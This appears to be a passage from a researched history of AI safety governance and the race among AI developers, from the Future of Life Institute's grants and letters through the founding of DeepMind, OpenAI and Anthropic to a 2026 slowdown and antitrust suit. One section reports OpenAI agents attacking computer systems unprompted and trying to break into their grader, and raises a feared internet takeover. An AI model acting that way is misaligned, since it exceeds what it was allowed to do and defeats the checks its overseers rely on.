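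In 2015 the institute was still run entirely by volunteers, and its founders had not set up a research staff. They wanted to change what existing AI researchers worked on, which had so far been "techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose", according to the institute's first call for research proposals (Future of Life Institute, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*). The people who could make AI safer already had jobs in universities and companies, but most did not consider safety part of their work. Persuading them would cost much less than hiring a separate team. Tallinn chose the subject for a similar reason. In a passage quoted in Krakovna's *Jaan Tallinn on existential risks* (2015), he said he looked for areas where his own effort would make the most difference, and doubted that he could do much about inequality or global warming.

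### A private meeting in Puerto Rico

About 80 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, according to the Josef Korbel School of International Studies, where one of the participants taught. Tallinn paid for the meeting. The organising committee included the three founders of DeepMind, as well as Peter Norvig and his co-author Stuart Russell. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Huw Price also attended.

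The organisers kept the meeting private until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*. They let in no journalists, and nobody could repeat another person's remarks without permission. They explained in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) that these rules were meant to encourage candid discussion. Price had worried that scientists avoided strange-sounding risks to protect their reputations. In private, researchers could find out how many colleagues shared their concerns, and they could then sign a joint letter so that nobody had to speak up first.

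The programme began with law, economics and the question of how and when people might build human-level AI. The participants reached the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI rapidly improves itself, only late on the second full day. The speakers included Bostrom, Tallinn and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Yudkowsky sat on a panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind, with whom he had argued online in 2008 about whether a careful team could win the race. The organisers left more than two hours free each afternoon for smaller discussions on the beach.

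The open letter that followed called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and came with a list of research priorities. DeepMind's founders signed it, as did research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The letter did not call for a slowdown. Tallinn compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where the first task is to accelerate and the next is to steer. Signing did not require a company to give anything up, which probably helps explain why so many prominent people signed.

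By the end of the year Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who had both been in San Juan, had helped start OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind. They agreed with DeepMind's founders that AI safety mattered, but did not trust the founders to build AGI alone.

### Elon Musk's $10 million

The letter persuaded Musk to promise $10 million for the research. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, which Siegel (2015) reproduces in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. Nearly 300 teams applied for the first round of grants. In July 2015 the institute chose 37 of them and planned to give them about $7 million in total. Musk's contribution to that round was capped at $6 million, so Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million to fund good proposals that would otherwise have gone unfunded.

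The institute had expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and 15 per cent each on education and on law, ethics and economics. The grants listed in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* came fairly close on policy, since the joint Oxford–Cambridge centre received $1.5 million. Four grants for conferences and education came to about $449,000, or only 6 per cent. Most of the remaining projects were technical:

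- Paul Christiano studied how an AI could act as its human operator would have acted, without having to ask each time.
- Thomas Dietterich worked on programs that notice when they are in a situation their designers did not foresee, and then behave cautiously.
- Owain Evans tried to work out what people want from the choices they make, allowing for the fact that people procrastinate and act on impulse.
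- Michael Wellman looked for ways in which automated traders might destabilise financial markets.

Some grants were small. AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive, received $49,310. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a smaller grant from Oxford would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

The policy centre was the part of this round most relevant to technology races. The institute had asked applicants to judge possible policies partly by whether anyone could verify and enforce developers' compliance. The award shows how small the field was, since Tallinn had co-founded both the institute that gave the money and the Cambridge centre that received part of it, and Musk advised both.

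Eighteen months into the projects, grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. But Open Philanthropy worried in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that some researchers might have relabelled work they would have done anyway. In 2015 it had also noticed that few of the projects dealt with deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Long application forms and small budgets may have deterred some leading laboratories. One of the reviewers was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

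The grants probably did more for the subject's reputation. Ordinary academic funders were becoming willing to pay for safety research. The US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and he argued for including similar language in one of its calls for proposals.

### Paying for research on races

In a second round of grants in 2018, the institute gave another $2 million of Musk's money to ten projects. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) quotes Tegmark as saying that humanity had to win "the race between the growing power of AI and the wisdom" with which people manage it. All developers are on the same side in that race, and a donor can help them by funding work on how to manage AI wisely. This idea is close to Bostrom's differential technological development.

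A quarter of the money went to two projects on rivalry between developers. Allan Dafoe's governance programme received $276,000, partly to study how countries could verify agreements about AI. The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to study what would make developers keep a safety agreement.

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, 2020) modelled a race in which each team decides in every round whether to take precautions. Han argued that an agreement between rivals would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to monitor and enforce, so someone would also have to reward careful teams or punish careless ones.

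*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises a result from the same line of research, that punishing every unsafe team can leave society worse off when the race is short. If skipping a check brings society a benefit worth 20 but adds a 1 per cent chance of losing 100, society gains 19 on average, and a penalty that deters the team would lose that gain. If the possible loss were 10,000, society would lose 80 on average and the penalty would be worthwhile. A regulator therefore needs a fair idea of the danger before setting the penalty, which is hard to get for a new technology.

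### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar, the conference centre where biologists had drawn up rules for gene splicing in 1975. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the participants produced a list of principles. The organisers collected opinions from existing reports on AI, looked for overlap and wrote a first draft. They surveyed the participants before the meeting and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, added some and wrote competing versions of others. Everyone then voted on every version, and the organisers kept only those with at least 90 per cent support.

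The final list of Asilomar AI Principles had twenty-three entries. The fifth, "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The principle does not specify what cooperating involves, who would check that teams were doing it, or what would happen to a team that refused.

The voting rule made that vagueness likely. Just over a tenth of the participants could remove any principle, so one that would have cost several companies a lot of money had little chance of passing. Some signatories were uneasy even about principles that did pass. Dan Weld, a computer scientist in Seattle, agreed with the principle against assuming any upper limit on what AI will be able to do, but complained that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was coming soon, which he considered a distraction from unemployment and terrorism.

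Grant conditions had helped enforce the biologists' rules, but no single funder had that power over AI companies. In August 2018 the California legislature unanimously endorsed the principles in a resolution that imposed no duties on anyone.

In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) object to the lack of enforcement and also argue that an invitation-only meeting lets the people who build a technology decide which of its risks deserve discussion, leaving everyone else to react. They add that many organisers of the 1975 conference met 25 years later to discuss its legacy, and that participants at that meeting agreed its model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had become polarised by then, and scientists had too much money at stake to seem impartial, much like AI researchers by 2017.

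### What the signatories did next

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has collected 5,720 signatures. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google and Musk signed, and research leaders at OpenAI endorsed the principles. Their companies went on to compete to build the most powerful systems. Musk founded xAI in 2023. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) lists it with DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies founded specifically to develop AGI, and notes that the leaders of the other three have signed a statement that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

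This doesn't prove that anyone broke the fifth principle, since companies can compete hard and still share safety research, as several of these have. But a promise gives rivals little reassurance if nobody can prove that it was broken, and each company had as much reason to hurry after signing as before.

In July 2018 Tegmark announced a separate, more specific pledge about weapons. Its signatories promised not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack people without a human decision. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 244 organisations and 3,187 people had signed by February 2019, including Google DeepMind, Hassabis and Musk. In February 2025 Google dropped a broader promise not to use AI for weapons, which it could do easily because it had made that promise only to itself. This did not necessarily break the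 2018 pledge, since a weapon can use AI and still leave the decision to kill to a person.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The Future of Life Institute first moved from private agreement to public pressure over weapons. Its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported that thousands of scientists and other people were signing a letter calling for a worldwide ban on offensive autonomous weapons. In November 2017 the institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of small drones that hunt down individuals. The institute's *Our history* says the film has had more than 100 million views.

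The campaign had its quickest success in South Korea. In 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology planned to open an AI weapons laboratory with a large arms company. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, organised a boycott with the Future of Life Institute's help, and more than 50 leading researchers from 30 countries joined. The university gave way in less than a week and promised not to work on autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. It needed to collaborate with foreign colleagues, so the boycott worked much like a large enough charge on a careless developer in the commons example.

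Governments do not depend on AI professors in that way. Tegmark wrote in early 2019 that the United Nations effort to limit these weapons had collapsed. Those talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. In September 2026 ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to begin negotiating one.

### Six months' pause, then a ban

OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023. Later that month the institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted companies and outside experts to use the pause to agree on safety rules. They wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The letter now has 31,810 signatures. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, signed, as did Musk and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of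 Apple.

No leading company announced a pause, and Musk unveiled xAI less than four months after the letter. But the letter started a worldwide argument about whether AI was moving too fast, and politicians who had ignored the subject had to take a position on it. The letter also cited an Asilomar principle that called for careful planning for advanced AI, and argued that nobody was planning that carefully.

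Blue and Hogan observe that the biologists paused their work before writing rules, whereas the AI researchers wrote their principles six years before the call for a pause. When that call came, companies had already invested billions of dollars in the work they were being asked to pause.

In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date. The ban would last until there was wide scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely, and "strong public buy-in". The institute's website has recorded 106,385 signatures, more than three times as many as for the pause. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, signed it, as did people who had little to do with AI and often disagreed on other issues. They included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald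 Trump, and Susan Rice, who had advised Barack Obama.

In Puerto Rico the organisers had wanted signatures from people who built AI, but now they wanted to show politicians that a ban would be popular with voters of all kinds. That same month the institute released a survey in which three-quarters of American adults said they wanted strong regulation of AI development. But answering a survey or signing a statement takes little effort. No country that is home to a leading AI company has enacted the ban.

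### A race that nobody wins

Tegmark has called the competition to build superintelligence a "suicide race", because everyone loses if anybody's system gets out of control. Aguirre argues that companies and governments race because they think intelligence will give them power, and because each believes it would use that power better than its rivals. He thinks they are mistaken and calls AI the race's "inevitable winner", because a system that thinks much faster than its owners, and that they cannot understand or predict, would take power from them.

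The argument's effect on a government depends on how much of it the government believes, as with MIRI's case for a halt. Suppose a government values winning the race safely at 10, both sides stopping at 0, losing to a rival's safe superintelligence at −10 and a catastrophe at −100. Suppose also that each side is equally likely to win if both race and, for simplicity, that the risk of catastrophe is the same whether one side races or both do.

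| Risk of catastrophe | The rival | Result of racing | Result of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | stops | −12 | 0 |
| 20% | races | −20 | −28 |
| 5% | stops | 4.5 | 0 |
| 5% | races | −5 | −14.5 |

A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent will stop racing only if it is sure that its rival has stopped, so it needs reliable inspections more than threats. A government that puts the risk at 5 per cent will race whatever its rival does, even though both would do better if both stopped, and only a penalty will hold it back. Such estimates are plausible. Dafoe's proposal, in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*, cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

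Letters can convince readers that the risk is greater than they thought, but they give the institute no power to inspect or fine laboratories. Han's argument about safety agreements therefore applies to the institute's campaigns too. Without rewards or penalties, a developer who refuses to stop still gains on one who agrees. Musk's conduct in 2023 fits this argument, whatever his motives.

Aguirre's reply is that the means of changing the incentives already exist, and that "political and social will" is what is missing. On this view a letter is useful if it helps to create the support that a law needs. He proposes four kinds of law:

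- Developers would have to measure and report the computing power they use.
- Governments would cap that computing power, both for training an AI system and for running it, partly through security features built into the chips.
- Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent would be liable for any harm, even if they had not been negligent. Makers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability.
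- The most dangerous systems would need proof of safety before anyone built them.

Liability resembles the tax in the commons example, but it works less well for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and nobody can sue after human extinction. The caps matter more for those disasters. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, though he accepts that long-term control would require international agreements.

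### Vitalik Buterin's gift and the work of 2026

For its first seven years the institute was a small charity. It spent $3 million in 2018, mostly on research grants, and around that time a $100,000 grant for general running costs was large enough for Open Philanthropy to publish its reasons and reservations. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, who had also given to MIRI, donated a large amount of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. Longterm Wiki, a partly machine-written reference site, values the gift at $665.8 million and reports that the institute turned part of it into an endowment. If that valuation is right, the gift was worth more than 200 years of spending at the 2018 rate, although the price of such a currency can collapse while the owner is selling it.

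That July the institute announced a $25 million grant programme on existential risk. The encyclopaedia article *Future of Life Institute* attributes the funding to Buterin. The institute no longer depended on Musk or anyone else running an AI company. It could afford permanent staff to lobby governments and campaign, and it now has more than 35 employees in the United States and Europe.

Much of its work in 2026 has concerned harms that are already happening. In March the governor of Florida, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners. They planned a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for residents to report harm. In September the institute and six governments helped sponsor the New York forum where ministers called for talks on autonomous weapons.

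In February Tegmark responded to an ultimatum from the US Department of War by saying that people's safety and rights must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy". Eight years earlier he had been collecting promises from companies, but now he wanted lawmakers to write the limits into law.

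## AI companies founded to make the technology safe: DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

People who shared Tegmark's fears about AI founded three of the companies that he now wanted lawmakers to restrain. DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) went on to lead the development of the technology that had worried their founders. The founders had an argument for taking part, which runs roughly as follows:

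1. Somebody will build AGI, because it is too valuable for everyone to leave alone.
2. The outcome depends heavily on who builds it first and how careful they are.
3. If careful people stay out, careless people will get there first.
4. Careful people should therefore build it themselves, and stay at or near the front.

Drexler had reasoned in much the same way about nanotechnology. The weak point in this reasoning is that a new competitor may change how the others behave. Suppose the first AGI would carry a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe without the careful company. The company would cut this to 10 per cent if it built the AGI first, and it has a one in three chance of doing so. If its rivals carry on as before, the overall risk falls to about 23 per cent. But if the extra competition makes them hurry and their risk rises to 40 per cent, the overall risk is 30 per cent, the same as without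 the company. If they copy its good habits instead and their risk falls to 25 per cent, the overall risk is 20 per cent.

### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed video games, founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg. Legg had argued with Yudkowsky about AI safety two years earlier. The early investors included Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk. Musk later said he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to earn a return.

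Hassabis hoped that when AGI came close, the leading scientists would slow down and finish the safety work together. Like Drexler's consortium, this plan required the careful developer to be far enough ahead to have time for it.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, after Musk had tried to put together a rival bid. DeepMind's founders insisted that Google not put their technology to military use and that an ethics board oversee it. The journalist Hal Hodson reported in 2019 that a separate legal agreement gave this board, rather than Google, control of AGI if DeepMind achieved its goal of building it.

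Google never published the names of the members of DeepMind's ethics board. They reportedly met in 2015 at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and within months Musk was helping to set up a competitor. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence until Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2023, under pressure from ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. The ethics board was based on a private contract between a parent company and its subsidiary, so outsiders could not enforce the contract or tell whether either side had kept to it.

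### OpenAI's founding emails

Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made many of its founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins with an email to Musk on 25 May 2015 from Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that a non-profit would own on behalf of the world.

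The plan Altman sent in June had several safeguards. Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology when the right course was not obvious. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their pay would not depend on what they built. In November Altman added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

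Greg Brockman, another founder, wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a "neutral group" and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Musk replied that starting with $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should announce $1 billion. On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to all of OpenAI's founding staff, and the next day OpenAI raised their salaries by $100,000. By February Musk was comparing OpenAI with DeepMind, the leader in the field. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would "get whipped" unless it hired the best people in the world.

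The emails call for some caution because opposing sides in a lawsuit released them. In 2015 Altman also wanted Musk's support, so he had good reason to mention a company Musk distrusted. But the same fear appears in messages about pay and recruitment that nobody wrote for an audience.

OpenAI received much less than the $1 billion it had been promised. Its own figures, reported by Fortune (2024), were less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk left in February 2018. According to an OpenAI blog post quoted by Entrepreneur, he put OpenAI's chance of success at zero and said he would build a competitor inside Tesla. In December 2018 he told his former colleagues that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. The founders had set OpenAI up as a charity so that profit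 would not influence them, but a charity could not raise enough to keep up with Google.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned its original purpose. A jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Four weeks later, a judge dismissed a separate case in which Musk's AI company, xAI, accused OpenAI of taking trade secrets (Stempel, 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*).

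### The objection to openness

At first OpenAI's founders hoped that giving AI to everyone would make it safe. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that good people can restrain the occasional bad one because they outnumber the bad, and that many AIs could do the same, whereas nothing would restrain a single AI far more powerful than the rest.

Six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Alexander (2015) replied in *Should AI Be Open?* with a story about the atomic bomb. In it, the leading thinkers of the 1920s are so afraid that one country will monopolise the bomb that they invent a version anyone can make from car parts. They post the instructions to every household. A bomb built slightly wrong destroys half the planet, and someone makes that mistake within a week.

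Alexander then described a race between Dr Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes, and Dr Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr Amoral wins any fair race, because testing takes time. The hope had always been that the best researchers would join Dr Good and give her a lead large enough to leave time for safety work. If she publishes her work as she goes, Dr Amoral can download it and switch it on while she is still testing, so the most careless person in the world determines how fast everybody moves.

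Alexander accepted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control. People would then have time to adjust many roughly equal systems until they worked well together. His objection applied only if AI jumped suddenly from weak to superhuman and was then hard to correct. He suspected that OpenAI's founders understood this and had acted out of "desperation", because other teams were moving too fast for a careful team to keep up.

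A person whose name is redacted sent Musk the essay on 2 January 2016 and asked for his counter-arguments. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, largely conceded the point. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and that the "Open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI, not that OpenAI had to share the science. He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, partly because it attracted recruits. Musk answered "Yup". They did not hide this entirely, since in March Brockman proposed telling *Wired* that OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology.

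OpenAI became less open. In 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months. In 2023 it did not disclose the size of GPT-4 or how it had trained the model, citing both safety and competition. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered, because both were reasons to withhold the same information.

The sudden jump Alexander feared did not come in the following decade. Other companies released powerful models for anyone to download, and people misused them, though without causing an existential catastrophe. But his argument gets stronger as progress speeds up, because defenders have less time to respond to whatever the least careful developer does.

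### A promise to stop competing

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

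In the 2013 race model, a promise like this would reduce the enmity between teams, because a developer willing to help the winner has little reason to cut corners to beat it. No other leading company has made an equally direct offer to give up first place.

The clause leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious and whether it is close, and a company can easily get both judgements wrong in its own favour. If two companies had each signed such a clause, and each thought it had a 60 per cent chance of finishing first, neither would believe the other was ahead, so both would carry on. The founding emails suggest that judging whether a rival is safety-conscious would also be difficult. Musk thought a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news", and OpenAI was founded because its founders did not trust DeepMind, the most obvious candidate for its help.

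OpenAI has never used the clause. It came closest to joining another project in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and approached Anthropic about a merger. Anthropic declined. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. In 2015 Altman had wanted a board that could withhold a dangerous technology, but a board has little power to do that if the people who understand the technology can take their knowledge to another company.

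### Anthropic and the hope that rivals would copy it

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in early 2021. Tallinn led the first investment round, of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried led a round of $580 million in 2022, a few months before FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he had founded, collapsed.

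Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains the reasoning behind Anthropic. He writes that he thought the chance of disaster from AI depended on developers' choices, though people used to talk about it as if it were fixed. In his view, a company that made good choices could lower the risk from its own systems and from other developers' systems. Rivals could adopt the safety methods it published, and would have to match its practices to attract the same staff and customers. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

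Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. In the commons example with ten developers, a careless company would now lose something it wants, and if it loses more than 8 units, it will take care without any agreement. But this works only for practices that recruits or customers can see and care about, and few of them would notice if a company spent less time testing a model.

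Amodei also denies that his strategy depends on finishing a safe AI before someone else finishes a dangerous one. That removes much of the second step in the founders' argument, because which company is first matters less. He still applies that step to countries, and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do.

Anthropic's main attempt to set an example was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy was modelled on biosafety levels, which descend from the Asilomar rules on gene splicing, and matched the required precautions to what a model could do. A model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need much stronger protection against theft and misuse. Under the policy, if Anthropic's precautions fell behind its models, the company would stop training more powerful models until the precautions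 caught up.

Anthropic's rivals copied the form of its safety policy. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to adopt such policies. Governments deserve some of the credit, because Britain had asked companies for their safety policies before its 2023 summit.

The promise to stop was harder to spread. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training unilaterally, arguing that this would do little good if less careful companies carried on. The level of care both companies promised now depended on what their rivals did. Conditional promises can keep a group of companies committed if everyone can see who is keeping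 them, but otherwise one careless developer, or even a rumour of one, releases all the others from theirs.

### The slowdown of autumn 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatories, that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Sutskever was among those who added supporting comments.

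In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

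He thought the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause had "made little sense", because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now considered the models an "almost endless gold mine" of evidence, and thought an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work among their staff with nearly the same access as employees. Then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators. This was a better start than another set of principles, because evaluators inside each company could tell the others whether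 it was keeping its commitments.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) from theft and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

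The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, calculated how much time the world would gain before dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave a median of 2 to 3 days but thought this slightly too low. The gain is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with existing models and use what they learn when the run begins.

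That estimate measures only time, but Amodei's main reason for the delay was to make the next model safer and harder to steal. The six weeks may be very useful if Anthropic does that work, even though they delay AI as a whole by only two or three days. A delay that short wouldn't make up for failing to do the work.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on more capable AI until 14 days after training it. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. The forecasters think these waiting periods would matter more than the delay, because they recur with every model:

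| Measure | Expected postponement | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 60–90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |

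These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the waiting periods apply throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, so their result is not independent confirmation. The delays are this short because researchers could use the previous model, which would be only slightly worse, while they waited. Even the longer delay is about a third of the shortest time that Amodei said he wanted.

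In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had understood the September essay as an offer to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he revised the offered speed from 50 to 85.

Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He and Amodei disagree largely about how long the safety work will take. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If researchers need another year or so, that lead might cover most of it. Lifland thinks they need many years, which the United States could not give them without losing its lead or reaching an agreement with China.

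OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to go below certain levels of "perplexity", a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they can understand and monitor AI better. A lower score generally means a more capable model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought this would help, but less than other limits would. Developers could manipulate the score, and Pachocki noted that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture progress made after pretraining.

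### An illegal agreement?

On the day Amodei published his first essay, Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably in public. Six days later, on 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the services' providers in a federal court in California. They claim that the leaders' statements amounted to an unlawful agreement that would slow improvements and so make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

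The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, but they object to rivals doing so together. They cite the employees' July statement as an early sign of coordination. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies control its safety through private agreements.

Antitrust law exists to protect customers, whom the commons example leaves out. If the ten developers agree to take care, each ends at 0 instead of minus 10, but this does not count what customers lose while they wait for better products, or what they would lose in a disaster. American courts have been reluctant to let competitors weigh these losses for themselves. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors cannot justify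 an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

The subscribers still have to prove that there was an agreement, and three executives' praise for a rival's essay doesn't necessarily show that they made one with him. But a binding promise to limit the pace of AI, which Amodei's second step requires, would be much easier to challenge.

Amodei had foreseen this and asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could start work without waiting for an exemption or a new law. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies a waiver, because they could use it to collude. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed another way of organising safety talks. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation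 altogether.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown that makes everyone safer may also protect whichever company is ahead. Amodei himself listed as an advantage that companies could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Much of the difficulty would go away if a regulator set the limits, since the companies would not have to agree on them. Amodei proposed something close to this in November, when he asked for a law allowing the government to block the training or release of dangerous models.

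### Did the safety companies cause the race?

Critics say these companies created much of the competition they now want to restrain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and draws its rivals into both races. He considers this a bad trade-off because even the best safety practices at Anthropic are, in his view, badly inadequate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company was preparing to go public and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself.

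The history supports part of this charge. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they feared Google and DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Musk has since founded xAI, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. Each new company hired scarce researchers and raised money that might otherwise have gone elsewhere. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT also pushed Google to rush out its own products.

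It is much harder to say how long AGI would have taken without these companies. Large companies were already spending heavily on neural networks in 2015, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Altman's first premise, that nobody could stop AI, may well have been right. But AI might still have come later without these companies, and even a few years' delay would have been valuable to people who thought safety research was behind.

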